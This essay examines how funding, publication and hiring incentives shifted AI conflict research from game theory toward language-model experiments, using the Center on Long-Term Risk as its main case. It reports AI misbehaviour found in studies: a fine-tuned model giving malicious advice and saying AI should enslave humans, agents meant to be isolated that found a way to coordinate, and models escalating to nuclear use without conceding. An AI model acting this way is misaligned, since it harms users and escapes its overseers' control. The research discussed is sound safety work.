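# How publication, funding and hiring incentives shape theory and experiment in multi-agent AI safety

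## What are theoretical and experimental research on AI conflict, and what makes work legible?

AI conflict research is work on preventing harmful bargaining failures, threats and fighting between AI systems, or between the parties those systems act for. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, and takes much of its vocabulary from game theory and the study of war. Most safety research studies whether a single system does what its developers intend, whereas AI conflict research is motivated by the concern that two systems could each do so and still leave everyone worse off.

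Research on AI conflict is theoretical when its main result is a theorem, a formal model or a conceptual argument about how agents would or should behave, and experimental when its main result is a measurement of trained systems. Today those systems are mostly language models, the systems behind chatbots. The field began mostly with theory, but much of it is now experimental. Experiments may simply answer more of the questions that matter. They might also be favored largely regardless of their answers, because funders, reviewers and employers can more easily see what an experiment has achieved. Weighing these explanations requires a fairly concrete picture of each kind of work.

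### Why capable systems might bargain badly

DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* defines bargaining as any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources. Its examples for AI systems include legal settlements and the allocation of computing power. Such disputes are games in the technical sense. A game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of actions. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two firms in a lawsuit both want to save on legal fees, but each wants a settlement that favors itself.

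*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, uses "conflict" for any outcome of a mixed-motive game where another outcome would have made at least one party better off and none worse off. Both war and the overfishing of a shared lake until no fish are left count as conflict under this definition.

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists ways in which even very capable, rational agents can fail to reach an outcome they all prefer, adapted from the political scientist James Fearon's work on the causes of war. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) One side may have private information about its strength, and the other may gamble that it is weak. Or the parties may be unable to make a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that its maker can prove it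 will carry out. For example, a country that expects its rival to grow stronger may attack now, because the rival cannot bind itself not to use that strength later. The parties may also be able to commit, but do so to demands that turn out to be incompatible. Clifton adds preferences such as spite, which make a fight less unwelcome to the agent that holds them. He thinks pure spite is unlikely, but even a little of it would worsen the other problems.

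AI systems might handle some of this much better than countries do. An AI could let its counterpart inspect a copy of it, or build a successor whose goal is to honour a treaty. Clifton worries that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can make such arrangements. Clifton also worries about genuine commitments that clash, because proving that they are genuine does not resolve the conflict.

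Aligning each system with its owner would not remove the problem either. In a multi-principal setting, the interacting AI agents act for different people or organisations, and Hammond and colleagues point out that such agents can fight because their owners' interests diverge. These arguments establish that costly conflict between capable systems is possible, but not how likely it is, so people who accept every step can still disagree about how much research it warrants.

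### A theoretical question, with numbers

Suppose two AI systems have to divide 100 units of some resource. Each may demand 40 or 60, and each locks in its demand before seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each system gets what it asked for. Otherwise, they fight and destroy the resource, and both get 0.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 40 | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
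| A demands 60 | A gets 60, B gets 40 | both get 0 |

An equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. This game has two obvious equilibria, 60 for A with 40 for B and the reverse. Nothing in the game favours either, so A has to guess what B will demand. If A demands 40, it gets 40 for certain. If A demands 60, it gets 60 if B demands 40 and nothing if B demands 60, so demanding 60 has the higher expected payoff whenever A thinks the chance of B demanding 60 is below one in three. Suppose A puts that chance at one in five. It then expects 48 from demanding 60, and commits to that demand. B reasons in the same way, and both get 0. Both calculated correctly but were wrong about what the other would do. DiGiovanni does not assume that bargaining AI systems will reach an equilibrium, partly because agents can be wrong about each other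 in this way.

The obvious fixes do not work well. A and B could agree to split fairly, but if they had different ideas of fairness, they would have to bargain over which one to use. A could promise to drop to 40 whenever their demands clash, but then B should demand 60 every time.

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever their original strategies were. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. In the example, A and B agree beforehand that a clash will lead to a less destructive contest, and they still make the demands they would have made anyway. If both demand 60, each now gets 20 units instead of 0, and the other three boxes of the table stay the same.

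"Safe" means that the parties can accept without predicting who would have backed down or how likely a clash was. They lose nothing if their demands would have been compatible, and both gain 20 if their demands would have clashed. By contrast, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) discusses a choice between letting two people play Chicken (the game in which each driver wants the other to swerve) and giving each of them $5. Whether the $5 is an improvement depends on how the game would have ended, which nobody knows.

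The benefit depends on the demands staying the same. If A and B treated a clash as worth 20, the high demand would become more tempting, and A would make it whenever it thought B was less than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose both choose at random, with odds that make the two demands equally good on average. With a clash worth 0, each demands 60 a third of the time and gets 40 on average. With a clash worth 20, each demands 60 half the time and clashes rise from one game in nine to one in four, so the average is still 40 and the benefit is lost. If they keep to the old odds, the average rises to about 42. An SPI of this sort therefore includes an instruction to bargain as though a clash were still worth 0, and whether real agents would follow it is an open problem.

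Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalized this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each sends a delegate who can demand it or yield, with or without an army. If both demand it with armies, the resulting war is worth −3 to each country. The countries instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash without armies as if it were also worth −3. The delegates face a problem with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands, but a clash is now really worth 1 to each country.

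In general, if Π(G) is the outcome the delegates reach in game G, a modified game G′ is an SPI on G when, with certainty, every player values Π(G′) at least as highly as Π(G). To prove that a game G′ qualifies, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, widen the definition to any change in the players' strategies that leaves every player at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

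### An experimental question, in outline

An experimenter interested in the same problem puts two language models in a negotiation and gives each a goal that the other cannot see. She runs the negotiation a few hundred times, changes one thing about the models' prompt or training, and repeats the runs. Then she counts the agreements and the threats. Agreements are easy to count, but for threats she needs a rule, such as counting any message that announces a harm the sender would otherwise have no reason to inflict.

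Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, built a game close to the game of 40s and 60s. Two models share a pool of resources, and each has private projects that need a particular mix of them. Each model can send up to five messages before both submit their purchases simultaneously. If together they ask for more than the pool holds, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each, varying how compatible the two models' best plans were, and found that the models overdrew the pool in about 16% of rounds. The messages are not binding, so the experiment studies communication but not commitment.

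Other experimenters vary the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), the models haggle over second-hand goods and housing in different languages and with different assigned personalities. Of 430 negotiations, 279 ended in agreement, 118 ended when one side walked away, and 33 reached the turn limit. Persona research varies the training instead, with experiments on how it gives a language model lasting traits, such as spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, currently runs one agenda on model personas and another on SPIs.

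### Four parts of legibility

Legibility is how easily an outsider, such as a funder, reviewer or employer, can see and judge what a piece of work has achieved. It has at least four parts, none of which measures how much the work matters: how soon a result appears, whether anyone can count it, whether a non-specialist can check it, and whether an employer or AI laboratory can use it.

Surrogate goals took nine years to go from proposal to a test on language models. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives to an AI agent so that threats target something the owner does not care about. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017, and Oesterheld and Conitzer published a formal treatment of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which include surrogate goals as a special case, in 2021. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues,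 2026) tested the idea on language models five years later. Slow theoretical work does not explain all of that delay, since there were no language models worth testing in 2017. Experimental results can also become outdated quickly. The part of the 2026 study that involved fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) used GPT-3.5, which was several generations old by the time the study was published.

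Experiments seem to have the clearest advantage in counting, though a count may mean less than it appears to. In *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026), the language model GPT-4o, prompted to be disagreeable, accepted a deal in only 1% of runs. An agent ordered never to accept would score almost the same, so the agreement rate alone cannot distinguish a hard bargainer from one that refuses to deal. A further measure showed that the disagreeable agents had moved from their opening offer in 90% of runs.

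Theorists can produce counts too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose judging methods for constructing safe Pareto improvements by how often they succeed in randomly generated games. Readers who skip the proofs can then compare the success rates. The work is still theoretical in the sense used here because it involves no trained system.

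A competent referee can work through a theorem's proof and determine whether it is correct, without rerunning anything or trusting the people who wrote it. For example, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has an SPI under their assumptions is NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method does it quickly for every large game. A non-specialist has to rely on the referee's judgment that the proof is correct. But the referee cannot determine whether the theorem matters, because that depends on whether future AI systems will delegate decisions in this way and treat games of identical structure alike.

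The position is nearly reversed for an experiment. Anyone can understand that two models asked for too much and got nothing, and Yao and colleagues released their transcripts. The finding's importance is still uncertain because it depends on external validity, the extent to which a test result holds in real deployment or in later systems. But a funder who understands the result may assume that she also understands why it matters.

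A laboratory could take the 101 threat scenarios that Oesterheld and colleagues wrote and run them on its own models with little extra work. The study also checks for side effects on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, which a laboratory would want to know about before adopting anything. Theory can also produce something practical. Clifton suggests a manual for the people who oversee AI systems, on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. No one can apply that to a model immediately, and its value might not show until a high-stakes negotiation between AI systems took place.

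Many projects mix the two kinds of work. The surrogate-goals study takes its central idea and its standard of success from theory. A model passes if it responds to a threat against the surrogate goal just as it would to an ordinary threat. The study's main result is a measurement of language models, so it counts as experimental, although Oesterheld and Conitzer, who wrote the original theory, are among its authors. Any estimate of how far the field has moved from theory to experiments depends on how one classifies such projects.

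## Has research on AI conflict moved from theory to experiments?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the best-documented case because it publishes its research agendas, plans, hiring intentions and a list of its outputs. CLR is a small London charity that works on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), and it has long treated conflict between AI systems as a major source of them. For 2025, it planned to devote most of its research to experiments on language models. But its published work on bargaining had already declined by then, and it partly recovered in 2026.

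### The agendas of 2020 and 2024

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out CLR's first full agenda on AI conflict. Its questions come mostly from game theory, international relations and philosophy, and concern how AI systems could make commitments credible, which bargaining strategies avoid destructive fights, and what it means for an AI system to decide rationally. Clifton described much of the agenda as theoretical and listed as an open question whether such theory could influence how people govern AI.

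One of his examples, taken from the political scientist Robert Powell, concerns two countries that dispute an indivisible territory worth d to each. If they fight, the first country wins with probability p and war reduces each side's payoff by c, so the first expects pd − c and the second expects (1 − p)d − c. Suppose both trust a simulator that estimates the first country's chance of winning at p. They can then award the whole territory by a random draw with those odds, and each expects c more than it would from fighting. With d = 100, p = 0.6 and c = 20, war is worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second, while the draw is worth 60 and 40. The argument needs no data, but it leaves open whether real parties would trust the simulator or hand over the territory after losing the draw.

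Experiments had a place in the agenda from the start. Clifton gave one section to machine learning, partly because he doubted that the rational agents of game theory would describe every advanced AI system. Some might instead act on a messy collection of learned habits. In the same year, Clifton and Riché's *Towards cooperation in learning games* presented learning algorithms that aim for a jointly good outcome and punish a counterpart that seems to be departing from it. In two simulated dilemmas, the algorithms cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by others. This was an experiment on how agents treat each other, although it used purpose-built learning agents rather than language models.

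By 2024 the emphasis had shifted towards the character of individual models, though researchers still used games to test them. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed measuring traits that could draw language models into conflict, such as spite, vengefulness, an appetite for risk and a readiness to make large threats, and then finding out which kinds of training or prompting produce them. Riché was already training models to act spitefully in simple games modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma (in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both would do better if neither did), and then checking whether the spite carried over to other settings.

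Taylor acknowledged that no one could simulate a high-stakes conflict between powerful AI systems well enough to check whether a measurement predicted anything about it, and was "fairly uncertain" that findings on current models would transfer to later ones. Taylor had more hope that the work would benefit the people doing it. CLR's staff would learn to design and run experiments, which would help them if they had to change course later. Outsiders who wanted to contribute would get approachable problems to work on, which CLR had few of. Staffing was therefore already part of the case for experiments in 2024, alongside the scientific reasons.

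### The plan for 2025

*2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) committed most of CLR's research effort to "an externally legible empirical agenda" on language models, which it described as capacity-building research. The main reason was that many promising technical measures against s-risks would have to work through AI companies, government AI safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. CLR therefore needed expertise that these groups valued and working relationships with them. It wanted to be known as a leader in one area of research by the end of 2025.

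The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a reason beyond prestige to make its work legible to AI companies. A method for making AI systems less dangerous in a conflict achieves little unless the companies that build those systems adopt it, and they are more likely to listen to people whose work they know. But the same reasoning would support any visible experiments that companies found interesting, almost regardless of what they revealed about conflict. Taylor and Cook did restrict themselves to areas relevant to s-risks. To choose among those areas, CLR planned to consider tractability, fit with its team and opportunities for outside collaboration, but it did not list how much each area would reduce the risk of conflict.

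The plan did win attention. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had followed up its work on how training can give models malicious traits. This is good evidence that legible experiments can reach AI companies, but weaker evidence that they help with bargaining, because the companies took up the research on traits. Whether the same contacts will make the companies more receptive to proposals about safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is a separate question, and CLR had only begun to draft such proposals in 2025.

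The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) hiring plans for 2026 also favored experiments. CLR wanted one to three experimental researchers to expand its work on personas, and one conceptual researcher to work on "strategic readiness", which means working out when an intervention against s-risks is safe to promote and how it might backfire. That work is theoretical in a broad sense, but it is not research on how agents bargain. CLR was trying to raise $400,000, partly for these posts and computing power, and the request included no post for SPI research. Planned hires are a better guide to priorities than publications are, since each hire requires paying a salary, but these were only plans and they changed within months.

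Staff changes may also explain some of the shift. Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda, stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Taylor, who wrote the measurement agenda, became research director but left that August. In an organisation this small, replacing one person can change the direction of the whole research programme, even without a general incentive to produce work that outsiders can judge.

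### Counting CLR's outputs

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists 140 outputs, 67 of them from 2020 onwards. In the table below, each item counts once, in the year CLR lists it, whether it is a journal article, an agenda or a blog post. An item counts as work on interaction between agents if CLR labels it "multi-agent systems" or "safe Pareto improvements". Six unlabelled items also count because their abstracts concern conflict, bargaining or game theory. An item counts as a language-model experiment if its main result is a measurement of language models.

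| Year | All outputs | On interaction between agents | Language-model experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| 2021 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| 2026 (part of the year) | 15 | 6 | 6 |

Output on interaction fell from six items to two in 2023, two years before Taylor and Cook's plan and before the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had listed any experiments on language models. This timing suggests that experiments did not simply push out theory. On its *Transparency* page, CLR attributes its much smaller 2023 budget to a funding shortfall, which probably explains some of the fall. Some of CLR's theorists were also writing about other topics. Its list for 2023 and 2024 includes several pieces on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational, which have little direct bearing on how two AI systems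 would negotiate.

Setting aside agendas and plans, experiments on language models outnumbered theoretical pieces on bargaining by four to one in 2025 and by six to three in 2026. The 2025 list has five items on personas, of which four report experiments and one argues for the research programme. It also has one item on SPIs and two on other subjects. The 2026 list has nine items on personas. Six of these report experiments, and the others are an agenda, a list of project ideas and an argument about how to train models. The six SPI items in 2026 are three conceptual posts, an agenda, a plan for 2027 and a guide to testing language models.

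These counts are small enough that choices about what to include affect them. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), a theoretical paper on SPIs, has its own page on CLR's website but does not appear in the main list. Adding it would make the 2025 ratio of persona to SPI items five to two. The only SPI paper listed for 2025 first appeared in 2024, so without the missing paper there would be no new theory of bargaining in 2025. The list also omits the 2026 test of surrogate goals on language models, although CLR's Riché co-wrote it. One of the 2026 persona papers, published in *Nature* by Betley, Warncke and colleagues, extends an experiment already listed under 2025.

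A count of outputs also exaggerates how much of CLR's own time went into experiments. Experimental papers tend to have many authors, including several from other organisations. For example, researchers at Truthful AI led the 2026 study *Value Leakage*, to which one CLR researcher contributed. By contrast, DiGiovanni wrote most of the conceptual posts on SPIs alone. The count also leaves out unpublished work of both kinds. In 2025, CLR kept much of its strategic research private and had not yet released its experiments on what makes models spiteful. Nobody outside CLR can tell which kind of work the published list understates more.

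### From interacting agents to single models

No item in the table belongs to both of its last two columns. None of CLR's ten listed experiments on language models had AI agents bargaining with each other.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) changed its subject as well as its method when it chose to study personas, though it could have run experiments and still studied conflict. Taylor and Cook had named three candidates for the new agenda: personas, multi-agent dynamics, and getting AI assistants to help with strategic and conceptual research. Multi-agent dynamics meant how models behave in long interactions with one another, including negotiations. Taylor and Cook noted CLR's long-standing concern with conflict, and suggested that models in a long exchange might draw each other far from the conditions in which developers had trained them to be safe. Work on multi-agent dynamics would have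 been just as experimental as work on personas, and probably about as legible.

The persona experiments show how much the subject changed. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then behaved badly on prompts that had nothing to do with code, giving malicious advice and asserting that AI should enslave humans. Later that year, in *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested a way to limit such side effects. They trained a model with an instruction that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested it without the instruction. In one simple case, the training answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and the instruction was to always speak Spanish. The trained model answered in capitals but still in English. Both experiments provide evidence about how a trait spreads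 or fails to spread, but the only other party in either is a user who asks a question.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) gave reasons for the choice that do not depend on what outsiders can see. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* argued that no one has access to the future systems that matter and that no particular path to catastrophe stands out as likely. CLR therefore preferred research that would be useful across many scenarios, and research on malicious traits seemed to fit. In CLR's *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke, Riché and Tan added that personas looked like an "especially tractable" way to steer what models learn from training.

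How convincing this is depends partly on the goal. In the preface to its 2020 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) excluded hatred, sadism and other malevolent intent from the agenda's scope, though it supported some work on them separately. Its 2026 persona agenda put such traits near the centre and extended CLR's concern to AI systems that might want to create suffering outside any conflict. A sadistic system would not need an opponent to do enormous harm, so widening the agenda could well be right for an organisation whose purpose is to prevent suffering. But it still left AI conflict research with fewer people studying interactions between agents.

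The two subjects overlap, since spite is among the causes of conflict that Clifton listed. Unpublished experiments at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) come closest to joining them. CLR researchers examined whether models become spiteful after training on constant-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. If they do, developers who train models in competitive settings could unintentionally make conflict more likely. Even so, CLR's *Work with us* page describes SPIs, not personas, as its "main line of work on conflict between AI systems".

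### The return of theory in 2026

In February 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely. According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), outside participants told CLR that the subject needed more conceptual clarification and that CLR should also test models for plainly bad behaviour. A new SPI agenda followed in April. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers drop theory once legible work becomes available, since CLR returned to theory while its experiments were attracting more attention than ever.

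The revival was only partly theoretical, though. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) sets out three kinds of work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). One is conceptual research, including a case for SPIs that CLR can put to AI companies. Another tests whether current models endorse commitments or reasoning that would rule out SPIs later, and the third prepares AI assistants to do some of the research. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, described how he would carry out the tests and invited others to join him. Work on SPIs was once purely game theory, but it now includes prompting language models and recording their responses.

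The new agenda was also short of people. By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk described its progress on SPIs as "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It ran a four-week online course in August, partly to find recruits, and said it planned to hire for SPI research, which its fundraising request a few months earlier had not listed among the posts. It also advertised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* for a part-time research manager to support independent researchers on conceptual questions. Its experimental team had published mainly on how to make training affect some traits and not others, but had now decided to focus specifically on malevolent personas.

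CLR's priorities are therefore less settled than its plan for 2025 suggests. It can bring back a theoretical subject within months by publishing an agenda, although finding people who can do the research takes longer.

### Beyond one organisation

Researchers outside CLR's staff continued theoretical work on SPIs while CLR concentrated on personas. Sauerberg and Oesterheld released a paper in May 2025, revised that November, on SPIs that rely on commitments others can verify after the fact. They asked how hard it is to determine whether such an SPI exists. The answer varies across the three settings they considered. They found efficient methods in some cases and proved that the problem is hard in others, as Oesterheld and Conitzer had done under their own assumptions. Their 2026 paper continued this work.

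These papers show that theorists kept working, but the papers are poor evidence about theory in general because their authors have close ties to CLR. Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work while employed there in 2016, a year before Baumann's public post. When Sauerberg gave a seminar on SPIs in March 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) introduced him as a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin who had been a summer fellow at CLR. He had also been a visiting scholar at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. Some of the theory that left CLR's list may have moved to universities with the people who do it, which would not necessarily be a decline.

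Some experiments outside CLR study interaction between agents. In the 2026 studies, models shared a pool of resources, haggled over goods in several languages and negotiated with assigned personalities. None of these studies is on CLR's list. The turn towards single models may therefore be particular to CLR, but interest in experiments clearly extends beyond it. These few examples don't show how common either pattern is.

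A count of papers across the whole field would help, but the available surveys favor work that is easy to publish, which is the bias such a count would need to detect. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is among the broadest. Its compilers tried to include early-stage work that is hard to judge from outside, but they concede that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", by which they mean problems on which someone can already write a paper. A theorist who spends two years on a question before publishing would barely appear in such a survey, while an experimenter who publishes three papers in that time would appear three times.

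Even a complete count of papers would not show whether experiments have drawn researchers away from theory. Until a few years ago, no language model could negotiate, so experiments on them could only increase, and their share of all papers would rise even if every theorist carried on as before. Answering the question would require tracking who worked on bargaining theory in 2020, what they work on now, and whether anyone has replaced those who left.

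## What do experiments on language models show that theory cannot?

Researchers may have turned to experiments because experiments became the better way to learn about AI conflict. When Clifton wrote his agenda in 2020, theorists had no AI negotiators to observe. Companies now sell agents built on language models. Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives the example of Perplexity's shopping assistant, which makes purchases for its users. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from two AI safety groups describe how roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and coordinate.

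Game theorists usually take an agent's preferences as given and work out what it should do. A language model's preferences come from its training, and no axiom of rationality implies that a particular kind of training will produce a generous or vindictive negotiator. The emergent misalignment experiments found that teaching a model to write insecure code made it malicious in unrelated conversations, which few people would have deduced.

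Theorems about bargaining also depend on assumptions about the bargainers. Oesterheld and Conitzer's proofs cover only delegates that avoid plainly worse actions and treat games with the same structure alike. If a language model does not behave this way, the proofs do not apply to it. A few hundred runs can show whether a model meets these assumptions, and DiGiovanni has proposed similar tests for reasoning that would rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs).

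Experimenters can also find out quickly that they are wrong. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and by late May *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) had reported how GPT-4 played against other models. In 2020, a theorist who believed that AI negotiators would forgive an isolated betrayal had no way to check.

### Cooperation in the last round

A theorist can make an exact prediction about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, a 2023 study whose 2025 version appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues had language models play the game for ten rounds. The published version covered five models and 1,224 two-player games in all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 8 points each, and two who defect get 5 each. If only one defects, it gets 10 and the other gets 0.

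In the last round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, and the other player can't retaliate later, so both should defect. Nothing in round nine can change this, so both should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. If both players care only about their points and know this about each other, it predicts that they will never cooperate.

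GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a partner that always cooperated. But when a partner defected in round one and cooperated from then on, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It earned 90 points, compared with 72 if it had resumed cooperating in round two, but the pair's combined score was 100 rather than 154. Akata and colleagues note that constant defection is the equilibrium choice in a game of known length. GPT-4 does not seem to have used backward induction, though, because it played the last round no differently from the others.

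Affonso ran a much broader comparison, testing 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The table shows how often three models cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games.

| Model | Overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | In round ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
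| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

The last round is the clearest test of the theory. In earlier rounds, even a selfish player may benefit from cooperating if it expects the opponent to reward cooperation, but in round ten it should defect against any opponent. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, then never in round ten. This fits an older theory by the economist David Kreps and colleagues, in which a selfish player builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most final rounds, whereas people in such experiments typically do so 10% to 20% of the time.

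A theorist can explain Claude's behaviour afterwards by supposing that its payoffs include fairness as well as points. Theory had supplied most of the possible patterns, but nobody could use it to predict which developer's model would follow which. An SPI's designer therefore needs to measure the model's behaviour, whether or not fairness is part of its payoffs. If only points count, then cooperating in round ten breaks Oesterheld and Conitzer's rule about never choosing a worse action. If fairness counts too, the rule may hold, but anyone who designed an SPI from the points alone would have the wrong payoffs.

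The gap between 1.5% and 71.5% is less reliable than it looks, because the two models faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano and other cheap models played both one another and fixed strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. The leading models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial in each condition. It is fairer to compare how often the two models cooperated after each type of move by the opponent. The gap was very wide after the opponent cooperated, but both models rarely cooperated after it defected. Affonso's trial counts also conflict, with 54,560 for the cheap models alone but 51,906 in total.

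The data provide less evidence about bargaining, which is more relevant to research on AI conflict. Affonso included a game much like the game of 40s and 60s. Models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, asked for 32% to 41% of the total, and OpenAI's newest models asked for more. Affonso nevertheless concludes that how cooperative a model is and how hard it bargains are separate traits. This conclusion is tentative because the games between models on which he bases it did not include the leading Claude models. If it is right, even a very reliable measure of cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma would be little help in predicting how a model negotiates.

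### Why coordination fails

Experiments can also separate causes that lead to the same bad outcome. Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a game where two players each prefer a different meeting place but get nothing if they go to different ones. A player gets 10 points for meeting at its own favourite and 7 for meeting at the other's. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two places. A self-interested player that noticed this should have matched its partner's choices and earned 85 points over ten rounds. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and earned 50.

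When researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's alternating moves in a repeated game, it was correct from round five onwards, but it did not use those predictions when it simply played. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate too. In a further experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4 and coordinated with it more often when it predicted first. A theorist who assumes that agents act on their beliefs would not have looked for this failure or for such a simple remedy.

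In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) found something similar in groups. In their simulation, GovSim, five agents built on the same model share a resource for up to twelve months. In one version, they fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons, and the remaining stock doubles each month up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake refills completely. If each tries to catch 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty the lake in the third.

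Textbook theory predicts that selfish agents will overfish, because each keeps all of its extra catch but bears only part of the loss. Most of the 15 models exhausted the resource, many of them in the first month. GPT-4o did best, with groups that lasted all twelve months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%). But selfishness probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because groups lasted significantly longer when the researchers added a reminder to the prompt. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the reminder as telling each agent how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. A selfish agent that understood the game would already have known this.

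Letting the agents talk also reduced overuse by 21%, although nothing they said was binding. In the simplest theoretical models, such talk should not change what selfish players take. It matters in practice whether agents are selfish or miscalculating, because those that miscalculate may need only better information, while selfish ones may need enforceable rules. GPT-4o's groups were vulnerable to selfishness too. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit, the number of groups that lasted the full year fell from eight to five, though the size of that effect is uncertain with only 15 runs in each condition.

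### Threats and deadlines

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to the kind of conflict that worries researchers. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, the two opposing models assessed the situation, predicted each other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

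Someone who believed in nuclear deterrence would have expected a side facing a nuclear threat to back down fairly often, but opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 moves at the nuclear level. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Bargaining theorists would also have expected some concessions, since war harms both sides and there is usually a settlement that both would prefer. The models had eight kinds of concession available and never chose one.

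The lack of concessions might be due more to the game than to the models. Every crisis ended with a winner, so a model that took winning as its goal had little reason to settle. Payne suggests instead that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. He could test these explanations against the first by adding a negotiated outcome that both sides would prefer to fighting.

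Payne also reports that mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of preventing it. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side found the other highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use on turn four and the game ended by turn seven. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Two copies of Gemini, which had little credibility with each other, crossed the nuclear threshold on the first turn. Three games are too few to establish a general rule, and the GPT-5.2 and Gemini games are evidence against the one Payne proposes.

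The effect of deadlines is more persuasive. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in its four open-ended games, and lost them all. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one of them. A theorist could explain this, since a side about to lose risks little by gambling. But someone who watched only the open-ended games might have certified GPT-5.2 as safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

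### Sensitivity to prompts

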